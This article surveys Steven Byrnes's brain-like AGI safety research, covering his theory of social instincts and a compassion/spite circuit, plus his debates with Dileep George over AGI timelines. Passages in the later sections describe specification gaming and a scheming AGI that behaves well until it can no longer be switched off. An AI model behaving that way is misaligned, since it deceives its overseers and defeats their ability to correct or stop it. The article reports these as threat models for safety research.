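# Steven Byrnes's 2024 review of his brain-like AGI safety research, and his plans for 2025

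## The 2024 review and the research problem behind it

Steven Byrnes works on AGI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophic accidents with artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that could, for example, write a business plan, found the company and run it for years without human help. He studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical kind whose learning algorithms would work broadly like the human brain's. His main project is to work out how the brain produces social instincts, the innate reactions and drives that give rise to compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness. On 31 December 2024 he posted a review of the year's work, *My AGI safety research—2024 review, '25 plans*, on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish and debate.

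The post has four parts. In the first, Byrnes explains his project on social instincts, argues that it matters for AGI, and describes enough progress that he calls 2024 a "banner year". In the second, he sets out his plan to put the neuroscience on hold and think about what a safe design for brain-like AGI would look like. The last two parts are a list of his 2024 blog posts and his acknowledgments.

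Byrnes describes himself as a physicist by training. According to *Steven Byrnes*, a short biography from the Foresight Institute, he earned his doctorate at UC Berkeley and worked as a physicist in universities and industry. He began blogging about AGI safety as a hobby in 2019 and was funded by grants in 2021 and 2022. Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute, which McCaleb co-founded, have supported him since August 2022.

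The 2024 post is the second of Byrnes's yearly reviews. The first appeared on 14 December 2022. He wrote none for 2023, and says at the top of the 2024 post that he guesses he "skipped it last year". In his next review, *My AGI safety research* ("2025 review, '26 plans"), he listed the 2024 and 2022 reviews as its predecessors.

Byrnes studies brain-like AGI as a threat. In a March 2023 talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, he called it a plausible "path to AGI", then said "threat model" was the better phrase for pessimists like himself. He wants neuroscientists to work out the social instincts long before anyone works out how the cortex models the world, because understanding the cortex would bring AGI closer, while understanding the social instincts might make it safer. In 2022 he told a reader that he expected to publish what he found about social instincts, since they affect what an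 agent wants much more than what it can do, but that he would probably hold back any part that might speed up AGI.

Astera, which funds Byrnes, has since begun trying to build brain-like AGI itself. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced that George, previously at Google DeepMind, would lead research on brain-inspired architectures, with more than $1 billion committed over the coming decade. McCaleb wants the result to be safe and aligned, so the two efforts may help each other. Still, George is trying to build the kind of AI that Byrnes is preparing for, and Byrnes had argued in a reply to George, published in July 2024, that AGI safety needs planning ahead.

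### The brain in two parts

The project starts from a division of the brain that Byrnes made in February 2022 in *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. A region learns from scratch if its outputs are random and useless to the animal early in life and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime, much as an artificial neural network starts from random numbers and improves with training. Byrnes puts the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum in this group, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. Together they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume.

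The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds circuits that the genome specifies directly. Byrnes compares them to the "business logic" in tax software, such as code that attaches a certain form whenever a customer files in California. When the body is cold, these circuits cause goosebumps. When it is short of food, they produce hunger, reduce fertility, dull pain, and start rewarding the cortex for getting food.

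In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a reward function scores what happens as good or bad, and the learner comes to favor whatever scores well. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner also builds a model of the world and uses it to choose actions that it expects to bring reward. In his account, the Steering Subsystem supplies the reward function, whose components are innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. One learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the rewards and data it gets, and he thinks similar kinds of cortex likewise learn to pursue status in a human and to bury nuts in a squirrel. Explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, differ from innate drives because they develop from those drives combined with a great deal of learned knowledge.

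In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), Byrnes responds to people who would credit a wish for justice to reason rather than to the hypothalamus, where hunger more obviously belongs. He argues that algorithms of this class do not become kind on their own. If the reward were fixed at zero for MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari, it would emit random outputs forever and never fight for justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, and others that orchestrate aggression. The MuZero example shows only that such a learner needs some reward, not whether that reward must be specifically social. The rodent findings are more direct evidence on that question, although Byrnes's expectation that they extend to people has not yet been confirmed.

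If the social instincts are separate circuits, an AGI could lack them and still be highly capable. Byrnes's evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but understand the world, and other people, perfectly well. He thinks AGI will lack these instincts by default. Developers may have to include a curiosity drive to get general intelligence, but nothing will force them to include compassion. They could instead reward the AGI for a growing bank balance or a better solar cell, and Byrnes expects the wrong choice to produce an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die.

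Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about learning from scratch. Byrnes says his side includes Randall O'Reilly and others in the connectionist tradition, which explains thought through networks of simple learning units, as well as Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George. He lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents. They hold that evolution built specialized modules into the cortex itself. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay in Asterisk by a researcher who had proposed related ideas in 2016, offers some support from anatomy. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions in those regions and left the cortex a more generic learning machine. But the finding is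 better evidence for detailed instructions in those regions than for a generic cortex, since a region can have few cell types and still start life with useful wiring. The essay acknowledges that the theory is "far from validated in its details".

### The symbol grounding problem

Because of this division, the project's main work is to explain how knowledge learned in the cortex can trigger innate reactions in the Steering Subsystem. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. You feel something at once, and on Byrnes's account the feeling starts in the Steering Subsystem. But everything you know about Jun, Xiu and cuteness is in the cortex, which learned it from scratch and stored it without labels. Byrnes pictures this knowledge as a vast list of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". A particular state of that list has to trigger a particular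 innate reaction, in circuits that formed long before you met Xiu.

Different parts of the cortex specialize, which helps a little. The location of a pattern may reveal that it concerns recent sounds, say, or large-scale visual scenes. But Byrnes argues that whatever triggers the reaction needs far more specific information than location provides. If Jun had said that *Fang* thinks you are cute, you might have felt something quite different, even though the two pieces of news consist of the same kinds of data.

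This is a form of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect to the things they stand for. The Asterisk essay traces the term to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In the thirteenth post of the series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes rules out two quick answers. He argues that the genome can't wire the right neurons in the cortex to the right instinct, because which neurons come to represent Xiu depends on the life a person has led. He also argues that it isn't enough to say the brain learns the connection, because learning needs a signal that marks right and wrong answers, and the source of that signal would still need explaining. Byrnes admits that his critics could answer that the problem has no solution and that the idea of learning from scratch is therefore wrong. He doesn't believe this, but he says it is possible.

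Byrnes can at least sketch a solution for simpler instincts. The Steering Subsystem has its own crude senses, separate from those of the cortex. A mouse, for instance, has an innate detector for a dark shape expanding overhead, wired to a circuit for running away. A gosling fixes on some object, normally its mother, between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and follows it from then on. Byrnes proposes that during those hours a crude visual detector picks out anything roughly mother-like and sends a signal that trains a learned predictor to respond strongly to whatever is in view. When the window closes, the training stops and the predictor keeps its settings. Its output runs along a fixed line to the Steering Subsystem, where an innate circuit can reward the gosling for staying close. This would let a fixed circuit respond to the look of one particular goose, which no genome could have specified.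 Byrnes offers this as practice with the algorithms and says he has not read enough to know whether geese really work this way.

Xiu's case is harder to explain, because no crude sense could pick out the meaning of Jun's sentence from its sound. In November 2024, Byrnes published a theory meant to explain cases like this. He had set a demanding standard for success. For each instinct, he wanted readable pseudocode (an algorithm in outline) that was consistent with everyday behavior and with evolution, and an account of how neurons carry it out.

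### Where the project stood in 2022

The review of 2022 shows how far he was from meeting it at the time. Byrnes spent nearly all his working time until May of that year on the *Intro* series, which he had started more or less by accident. While writing a technical post in late 2021, he noticed that it relied on many beliefs and terms that nobody else would follow, so he started a background section, which grew into 15 posts. A backlog of small tasks, two conferences, Covid in the family and the move to Astera took up his summer. He estimated that in the remaining months he spent about 45% of his time on the main project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach.

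He described his method in four steps:

- (A) propose plausible theories, or pseudocode, for how social instincts might work;
- (B) read the neuroscience of the relevant parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem;
- (C) try to match the two, and repeat;
- (D) if more than one theory survives, work out which experiments would decide between them and get someone to do them.

In the second half of 2022 he had worked almost entirely on step B. On how social instincts work, his verdict was "I still don't know." He also suspected that step D would prove impossible, since human social instincts may differ in important ways from those of rats and the necessary experiments can't be done on people. He still thought the work worthwhile, because several plausible theories would be much better than none. That modest standard matters when judging the progress of 2024, which came from steps A to C, because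 an idea that fits the existing literature can still be one of several that do.

Byrnes has kept revising the *Intro* series as his views changed, though he kept its two subsystems in both the 2024 and January 2026 revisions. In 2024 he replaced envy as the running example in the post on symbol grounding, because he had come to doubt that it is a social instinct. A child who sees another child's juice box may feel much the same frustration in front of an empty shop shelf, but with nobody to direct it at. The new example was a drive to feel liked or admired, which he is confident exists. In 2025 he turned the series into a 200-page PDF, partly for people who were unwilling to cite blog posts. The January 2026 revision has more on AGI and less on the brain. He added the design of reward functions to his list of recommended research programs, and a warning that programmers will control only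 the "childhood" of an AGI that keeps learning once it is out in the world.

### Why social instincts might help with AGI

In 2022 Byrnes gave two arguments for the project. The modest one is that it could contribute to a science he hopes for, which would predict what an adult will want (Z) from a set of innate drives (X) and an upbringing (Y). For an AGI, X is the reward function, Y is the training environment, and Z is the goals it ends up with. Humans are the one case in which we can observe kind and unkind adults in large numbers, but nobody can yet write down X for them. If we knew X, researchers would have real examples to build the science on, though Byrnes thought it would still be very hard.

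The bolder argument is that developers might borrow from the instincts directly. Byrnes warned against copying them "slavishly and unthinkingly", because an AGI with the full human set would have teenage angst, bloodlust and zero-sum status-seeking. Copying X would also not be enough to reproduce Z, because an AGI will probably not have a human Y: it may have no body, and it will be better able to modify itself. In the twelfth post, *Two paths forward* (2022, revised in 2026), he suggests that some editing of the instincts may be feasible. He thinks one circuit underlies compassion for friends and a separate one underlies schadenfreude and picking fights, so designers could strengthen the first and weaken the second. He expects side effects, and accepts that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

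Upbringing alone isn't enough either. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving human families, and Byrnes notes that these stories often end in severed limbs. A kind upbringing works on children because they have innate drives that respond to it.

One reader of the 2022 review objected that human kindness seems to fade as creatures become less like us, from other people to apes to octopuses, and that few people care about microbes at all. The reader worried that a powerful AGI with the same instincts would see people as people see microbes. Byrnes doubted that likeness is what counts. He guessed that people warm to elephants because their faces and movements trigger simple detectors in the brainstem, and a programmer could set an AGI's detectors to respond to whatever the programmer chose. He conceded that such detectors misfire, and that an AGI moved to compassion by teddy bears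 would also be a very big problem. His answer covers whom the AGI would care about at the start, but not whether the caring would last in something far more powerful than any human. The same reader had earlier asked how likely a randomly chosen person would be to use superhuman powers well. Byrnes replied that he had no strong opinion, though he thought leaving envy and the drive for status out of an AGI should help somewhat.

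He is franker about this in *Two paths forward*. If an AGI resembled humans in every respect, we could predict its behavior by looking at humans, but it won't, if only because its life will be so different and the reconstruction of human instincts will have gaps. He suggests that we may realistically hope to understand only the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for most social behavior. Arguing that the AGI is safe would then require a detailed theory of how innate drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which would fill a textbook that nobody has written. The bolder argument therefore depends on the modest one, because installing an edited set of human instincts in a machine first requires the science that predicts Z from X and Y.

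## Explaining how human social instincts work

In 2022, Byrnes wrote that he still didn't know how social instincts work, but he already had a hunch about the mechanism, which he called a "transient empathetic simulation". *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* illustrates it with a punch in the stomach. Over a lifetime, part of your brain learns which thoughts go with cringing, including "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with that one, so when you watch somebody else get punched, a weaker cringe signal reaches the Steering Subsystem. An innate circuit could treat that signal as information about another person's feelings and react to it.

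The simulation Byrnes describes differs from empathy in the usual sense, which is slower, often takes effort and tends to make people kinder. The simulation is as quick and involuntary as recognizing a chair, and it can serve cruelty as well as kindness. In schadenfreude, for instance, noticing that someone is unhappy makes you happy.

For years Byrnes had only the hunch, with no example of a particular social instinct that might work this way and no clear idea how the brain would carry it out. In *My AGI safety research*, his 2024 review, he says he found his example in late 2023, when he guessed that people have an innate "drive to feel liked / admired", related to the pursuit of prestige. He thinks it is innate partly because children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Adults are similar. Byrnes would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought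 highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for him. He also believes the desire exists in every culture but varies a lot in strength, and that some psychopaths seem to lack it, which he would expect more of a built-in drive like hunger than of a useful habit that everybody picks up. These are mostly everyday observations, and they don't rule out a habit that people learn very early.

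To use the guess, he first had to understand social status. He spent part of early 2024 writing two posts about it and a new fourth part for his series on valence, the brain's signal of how good or bad the current thought is. The new part replaced one he considered flawed. He spent the rest of the year mainly on the neuroscience, where many of his leads produced little. In April he published "Spatial attention as a 'tell' for empathetic simulation?", which he later called wrong. Another lead became *Intuitive Self-Models*, an eight-part series whose topics include hallucinated voices, multiple personality, spiritual awakening and the intuition of free will. Byrnes lists it among the posts with a less obvious connection to AGI safety.

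### Four ingredients

He published the resulting theory in November 2024 as *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch*. Explaining fear of spiders is a simpler version of the same problem, so it is a good introduction to the theory's four ingredients.

The brain first needs innate detectors. Byrnes thinks the brainstem spots a skittering spider from simple patterns of shape and motion. This detector also responds to centipedes and misses an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still. People have similar detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes proposes that these all switch on one signal in the Steering Subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He is confident about the detectors because nearly all animals have innate behaviors directed only at their own kind, such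 as mating, parenting and huddling.

Byrnes uses short-term predictors, small learning circuits found mainly in the striatum and amygdala, to explain why you get nervous when somebody tells you there is a spider behind you, which a detector can't explain. A predictor takes in what the cortex is representing, predicts whether a certain innate reaction is about to occur, and adjusts its predictions to match what the Steering Subsystem actually does. With experience, it learns to respond to the word "spider" or to a certain corner of the basement, and its output alone can trigger the reaction. Likewise, just thinking of an absent friend can turn on the conspecific flag.

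But a predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. Suppose you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the edge of your vision. If the predictor learned from whatever was on your mind, thinking about Taylor Swift would make you jittery from then on. Byrnes's third ingredient, the control of attention and learning, prevents this. The brainstem turns your eyes to the spider and forces the cortex to think about what you are seeing, which ends the daydream. The predictor's learning rate (how much it changes with experience) is also zero unless you are paying attention to what you see. The predictor therefore learns from real spiders but can still respond to imaginary ones.

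The fourth ingredient uses the same controls to read other people's feelings. The cortex has a model of how you feel, which normally has to agree with the signals from your body. Byrnes proposes that when you notice another person, the conspecific flag draws your attention away from those signals for a fraction of a second. The model can then settle into whatever best fits the rest of your thoughts. Since you are thinking about the other person, it settles into how that person seems to feel.

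Byrnes gives the example of Zoe, a tyrannical boss. He supposes that your brain has two predictors of physiological arousal, the bodily state of being keyed up. One uses what you see and learns while you are looking. Conversations with Zoe are often stressful, so it raises your arousal when she seems to be coming over. The other uses the cortex's model of feelings. It learns only while you are attending to your own body, so it learns just the trivial rule that feeling keyed up goes with being keyed up. When you notice Zoe, the model represents her feelings instead, and the predictor applies the same rule to them. Its output will be high if she seems stressed, whether or not you find her stressful. The Steering Subsystem therefore receives separate signals for how the situation feels to you and how Zoe seems to feel.

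Pausing the learning also addresses a weakness in the punch example. If the predictor kept learning while you watched other people get hurt, its cringe signals would turn out to be false alarms. It would gradually learn to distinguish their stomachs from yours, and the signal would disappear.

If this is right, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people feel, not to what they see or think. You may work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but your Steering Subsystem can't respond to that directly, because saxophones have no built-in meaning for it, whereas arousal, body temperature and goosebumps do.

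### The compassion / spite circuit

Byrnes's main example of an instinct built from these parts is his "compassion / spite circuit". If the conspecific flag is on while a predictor signals pleasure or displeasure, the Steering Subsystem can infer that someone else seems to be feeling it. The response depends on a setting that runs from friend to enemy. A friend's pleasure makes your valence more positive and a friend's suffering makes it more negative, which leads to compassion. These effects are reversed for an enemy, which leads to spite and schadenfreude.

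The strength of the circuit's response also depends on how much is at stake. Byrnes feels warmly toward both his boss and his neighbor, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because those interactions matter more. He proposes that the jump in arousal when you recognize someone tracks the stakes and scales the response up or down.

He presents all this in words and diagrams, without an equation, but a simple product captures the idea:

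change in valence = friend/enemy setting × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that you like your boss and your neighbor equally (0.5) and both seem equally pleased (0.6). If your boss arouses you at 0.8 and your neighbor at 0.2, your boss's pleasure gives you 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 of pleasure, and your neighbor's gives you only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. For an enemy (−0.5) who is suffering (−0.6) and arouses you as much as your boss does, the result is −0.5 × 0.8 × −0.6 = +0.24, so you feel schadenfreude, and the enemy's misery pleases you as much as your boss's good mood. Simple multiplication would fail at the extremes, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when people feel overwhelmed.

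He says much less about how the brain sorts friends from enemies. It may gradually come to class someone as a friend if you associate them with good things, such as being fed when you are hungry. He expects many other innate circuits to contribute, and leaves them for later work.

### Wanting to be admired

To Byrnes's surprise, the same circuit also seemed to explain the drive he had started from, the drive to feel liked or admired. Compassion means wanting Zoe to feel good, while this drive means wanting her to feel good when she thinks about you. That seems to require the Steering Subsystem to have information about whom Zoe is thinking about. Byrnes argues that the timing of the circuit's activation provides this information. Eye contact is one of the circuit's triggers, and when Zoe makes eye contact with you, she is almost certainly thinking about you, so the feelings you pick up at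 that moment are likely to be about you. After enough such moments, you come to want Zoe to be pleased with you more than you want her to be pleased in general. The same thing happens when people turn to face you, or walk up and say "hey".

In Byrnes's experience, compassion and the desire for admiration vary somewhat independently from person to person, even though he proposes that one circuit produces both. He explains this by differences in what tends to trigger the circuit. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a voice in the distance but reliably reacts to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she has a relatively strong desire for admiration. He suggests that many autistic people are closer to the reverse. They respond readily to people at the edge of their attention but avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming, which would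 make their desire for admiration weak compared with their compassion.

While working on social instincts, Byrnes changed his mind about whose admiration people crave. He had thought that you want Zoe's admiration to the extent that you admire her. He now thinks it depends on how high-stakes your interactions with her feel. They may feel that way because she has power over your life, or because of an innate reaction, such as one to tall people, who could win a fight. The two theories often make the same predictions, because admiring people gives them the power to hurt you. Byrnes mentions that his nine-year-old craves his parents' admiration but barely cared when a four-year-old idolized him. That fits either theory, since the boy presumably looks up to his parents. A better test is a boss whom you like only mildly but whose approval still thrills you. For that case, Byrnes relies on his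 own sense of how he would react.

He also sketches a "drive to feel feared". Psychologists who study status distinguish between prestige, which comes from admiration, and dominance, which comes from fear. Byrnes proposes a parallel circuit that rewards you when someone else seems to feel fear or submission, as when a rat submits by rolling onto its back. The evolutionary benefit would be getting first claim on food and mates without a fight. He notes a flaw: the circuit might also reward you for seeing a friend submit to a bully who is threatening you both. He suggests it could shut off whenever you are afraid yourself. He had already proposed an explanation of play in *A Theory of Laughter* (2023), which he considers a simpler example of progress toward the kind of explanation he wants.

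### Four kinds of reward

Byrnes developed the theory further in November 2025, in *Social drives 1* and a companion post two days later. He sorted the rewards from the compassion / spite circuit by whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
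| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want friends to be happy | Approval Reward: you want friends to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights |

A single circuit produces all four. The names refer to clusters of everyday situations in which it fires.

This helped Byrnes explain some less attractive behavior. Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to see a friend suffer. People can relieve that feeling by helping, but also by looking away or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not quite a person, or doing fine. On this account, the drive behind compassion also gives people a motive to dehumanize. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the answer is Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining that others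 admire their compassion.

Approval Reward replaced the drive to feel liked or admired and is a broader concept, which includes the desire for credit, the fear of blame and the following of norms. Because predictors respond to thoughts, you can get a faint version of the reward just by imagining how you look to people you admire. Byrnes would not be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, and he thinks it is what we sometimes call pride. It may help explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. Believing you won't be found out doesn't immediately remove the bad feeling of breaking a norm, just as knowing a spider is in a sealed box doesn't immediately calm you.

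One reader objected that Approval Reward could sustain a custom of punishing offenders but could not have started it. Nobody will win approval for punishing liars until people know that it is a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes answered that the first punishments could come from ordinary conflicts. If your sister argues for sushi when you want pizza, she is making your evening worse, so your friend/enemy setting for her shifts toward "enemy" and you get angry. Once everyone has learned that anger shows what a person cares about, people can get angry at liars to impress friends who value honesty. His answer depends on how the friend/enemy setting changes, which he admitted he hadn't worked out in detail.

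### How far the theory meets his standard

A year after publishing the sketch, Byrnes was "inordinately proud" of it. He felt he was now filling in gaps, where before he had faced "a wall of impenetrable mystery". He calls the two-part brain, the symbol grounding problem, the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid", and he feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the reading of other people's feelings. He is least sure of the proposed instincts themselves, the part of the theory that answers his original question, which he calls "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best".

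Byrnes had asked for readable pseudocode that fits behavior and evolution, along with an explanation of how neurons run it. The compassion / spite circuit resembles pseudocode because it has named inputs and a rule for combining them, but nobody could run it without knowing how the brain sets the friend/enemy input.

The theory fits much everyday behavior, perhaps too easily. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people sometimes feel compassion for a wounded enemy or admire a rival. Byrnes replied that the friend/enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention shifts, perhaps in the middle of a sentence that condemns Genghis Khan's killings and then praises his leadership. A setting this flexible can account for almost any mixture of feelings. The reader suggested testing the idea by measuring muscles in the brow and cheek while prompts alternated between a person's admirable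 and blameworthy sides. Byrnes doubted the experiment was worth doing because he could easily explain either result, since nobody would know what the subjects were thinking or how their expressions relate to cells in the hypothalamus. He acknowledges the risk of "post-hoc storytelling", and says he almost never has two plausible hypotheses to compare because it is hard enough to find one that fits everything. But if he could explain either result, the theory's fit with everyday life is only weak evidence for it.

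Byrnes made one prediction that researchers could check against personality data. People with naturally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should tend to care more about status relative to compassion. He says he didn't check this, and that it isn't a strong prediction because other factors probably matter too.

Byrnes argues on evolutionary grounds that if animals benefit from fixed ways of helping and hurting each other, they should also benefit from flexible, learned ones. He cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats will help another rat through their choice of arm in a T-shaped maze, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free other rats from restraints, but only rats they feel friendly toward. Both results show flexible helping, and the second fits the idea of a friend/enemy setting, but neither shows that rats simulate each other's feelings.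 As Byrnes points out, a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, so the spite half of the circuit has even less support from animal studies.

Byrnes's account is least complete on which neurons are involved. His best guess is that the conspecific flag belongs to one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. He thinks the friend/enemy setting is probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups, and scientists have not yet measured most of them. He suggests finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing where its outputs go, and studying each target as a candidate for the flag. He proposes similar tracing work in rodents for his theory of laughter. He reports no results from such experiments,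 so the last step of his 2022 method, getting someone to run the tests that would decide between theories, remains undone.

His main hope for speeding this up is connectomics, the mapping of every connection in a brain. He thinks a complete map of a mouse brain could arrive "within years, not decades", and that even a human map is possible well before AGI if funders support it. A human map would ease his earlier worry about relying on evidence from rats. It could show whether cells with the right connections exist, but researchers would probably still have to record from those cells to learn whether they carry the signals he proposes.

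## Why he works on brain-like AGI and not on language models

A theory of human social instincts will be most useful to AI safety if somebody builds an AGI that learns the way a brain does. Much of the field is instead preparing for a descendant of the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots and agents. In *My AGI safety research*, his 2024 review, Byrnes gives two reasons for not working on LLMs.

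His "diplomatic" answer is that nobody has built AGI yet, by his definition, so nobody knows what kind of algorithm it will use. Safety researchers should therefore prepare for several kinds, and far fewer of them are preparing for model-based reinforcement learning than for LLMs. This argument doesn't depend on his own forecast being right. In 2024 he told a reader that many alignment researchers, who try to give AI the motives its designers intend, don't consider his scenario the most likely but still give it more than a 10% chance. *My research agenda and work*, for example, bets on LLMs with added systems for continuous learning but allows that Byrnes's kind of AI could overtake them. The drawback of hedging this way is that little of the work would carry over if LLMs reached AGI first. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI has more in common with the programs that learned Atari and Go in the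 2010s than with LLMs, and he finds most research on aligning LLMs inapplicable to his problem. Presumably his research is just as hard to apply to LLMs.

Byrnes's "un-diplomatic" answer is that he guesses researchers on broadly brain-like paths will reach AGI, while everyone else will fail or drift toward their methods. In 2024 he expected LLM-style training to level off before it produced "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. "Granted, they haven't plateaued yet," he wrote. "But any day now, right?" He repeated the joke in his 2025 review, adding that LLMs would become ever more amazing tools but not a new species that could run the world by itself.

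He has never published his full case for this forecast. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) explained that if his ideas about what LLMs lack are wrong, they aren't worth spreading, and if they are right, they might help someone build AGI sooner. He published several parts of the argument in 2026, but readers still have to take some of the forecast on trust.

### The slot marked "reward function"

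Byrnes imagines that his research might be used by a team inventing brain-like reinforcement learning, whose code has a slot labeled "reward function". While their AI is weak, they fill the slot as researchers in this field always have, by trying something obvious and seeing whether the results are impressive. Sometimes the AI finds a way to score well without doing what they meant, which researchers call specification gaming. Then they switch it off, change the reward and try again.

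He expects this loop to fail catastrophically once the AI is capable enough. A competent AI with bad motives could behave well as long as that served its purposes, so the developers would see nothing to fix until they could no longer switch it off. If they notice the danger in time, they may search the literature for a reward function and a training environment that will work for the more capable AI. Byrnes wants that literature to be "full of clear explanations and viable ideas".

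Many things have to go right for this route to work, and one case Byrnes describes is discouraging. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published a design for a future AI, and Byrnes wrote a response arguing that it had an unsolved alignment problem. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about three years later, Byrnes said he was pretty sure LeCun knew of the response, but LeCun had not answered it and had shown no interest in helping. Developers might become more curious when their own systems start to frighten them, but LeCun's had not reached that stage.

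### The exchange with Dileep George

Dileep George is the kind of researcher Byrnes has in mind. George has compared OpenAI and its rivals to the successful zeppelin companies of the early 1900s, and himself to the Wright brothers, whose approach would eventually overtake theirs. In July 2024 Byrnes published a long reply to a podcast interview with George, and agreed with most of his technical views. Both men expect LLMs to fall short of AGI and think the key is the cortex's learning algorithm, which they believe is much the same across regions that handle things as different as vision and language.

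Neither was enthusiastic about government regulation of large training runs. Byrnes had argued in 2023 that pausing them would probably backfire if AGI turns out not to be an LLM, because a pause would push researchers to look for better algorithms.

George wants to find out how the cortical algorithm works, but Byrnes wants someone to solve the technical alignment problem first. Byrnes told George that studying the cortex would "basically not help" solve it.

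According to Byrnes, George thinks AGI will develop gradually, so people will notice problems and adapt. This view has considerable merit, because engineers have often learned to make machines safe by watching early versions fail, and safeguards are hard to design for an algorithm that nobody has written yet. Byrnes himself complains in his 2025 review that alignment, unlike neuroscience, offers little experimental evidence, because brain-like AGI doesn't exist.

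His reply to George depends mostly on how long a new kind of AI would take to go from first impressing people to being dangerous. Hardly anyone pays attention to a new algorithm until it clearly outdoes LLMs at something, and Byrnes cited the obscurity of George's own work as an example. After that, developers could quickly apply the LLM industry's chips, software and engineers to it. Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to the level of a competent adult would take months, and that people might have a couple of years to react, or even no time at all, though nobody has such an algorithm. If they had ten years, George's approach would look much better.

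Another of his arguments applies whether AGI develops quickly or slowly. Byrnes expects a scheming AGI to wait until it can win, just as people planning a coup don't usually stage a feeble one first. The danger could then grow steadily without a series of small disasters to learn from. Meanwhile, the AGI might be making its owners a lot of money, which would give them a reason to keep it running.

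Nineteen months later, on 25 February 2026, McCaleb announced that George had joined Astera, the institute that pays Byrnes, as Head of AI. Two days earlier, *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) had described new neuroscience and AGI divisions that would run semi-independently, like startups. George is to work closely with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose division studies how the brain constructs perception. According to *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a Forbes article reposted by QOSHE, George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year. He and McCaleb had bonded over their doubt that scaling up transformers, the design behind LLMs, would lead to AGI.

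McCaleb thinks brain-inspired AI could be safer because people would be more likely to understand it. Byrnes's division of the brain gives a reason to doubt this, since an AGI with something like a human cortex and a badly chosen reward function might think much as we do but have quite different goals. McCaleb also told Forbes that transformers lack motivation, among other things. If George's group tries to supply motivation through reinforcement learning, it will have to choose a reward function.

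Astera and Byrnes also differ on openness. In 2023 Byrnes urged AI researchers to stop publishing ideas that would bring transformative AI closer. Astera plans to publish its research openly, though it promises in *AI Safety* to weigh the potential harms of releasing code or results. *AI Safety* names Simplex, a group that studies how artificial and biological networks organize information, as Astera's largest safety effort and doesn't mention Byrnes.

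At the end of August 2026, Byrnes still listed himself as a research fellow at Astera. Judging by their titles, none of his LessWrong posts since February had been about George's appointment, so his opinion of it is unknown.

### What happened to the forecast

By early 2026 Byrnes had stopped saying that LLMs would plateau. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the podcast host Liron asked whether their progress had surprised him. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view, but supposed he would have guessed too low if forced to predict it. In June he added a note to his 2023 post, saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that each new version of the chess program Stockfish crushes the one before, yet chess engines still aren't going to take over the world. LLMs might also keep improving at some things while staying bad at others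 that he thinks transformative AI needs.

The revised forecast is harder to test because it can't be checked without a list of what LLMs will always be bad at, whereas a plateau would show up on a chart of progress.

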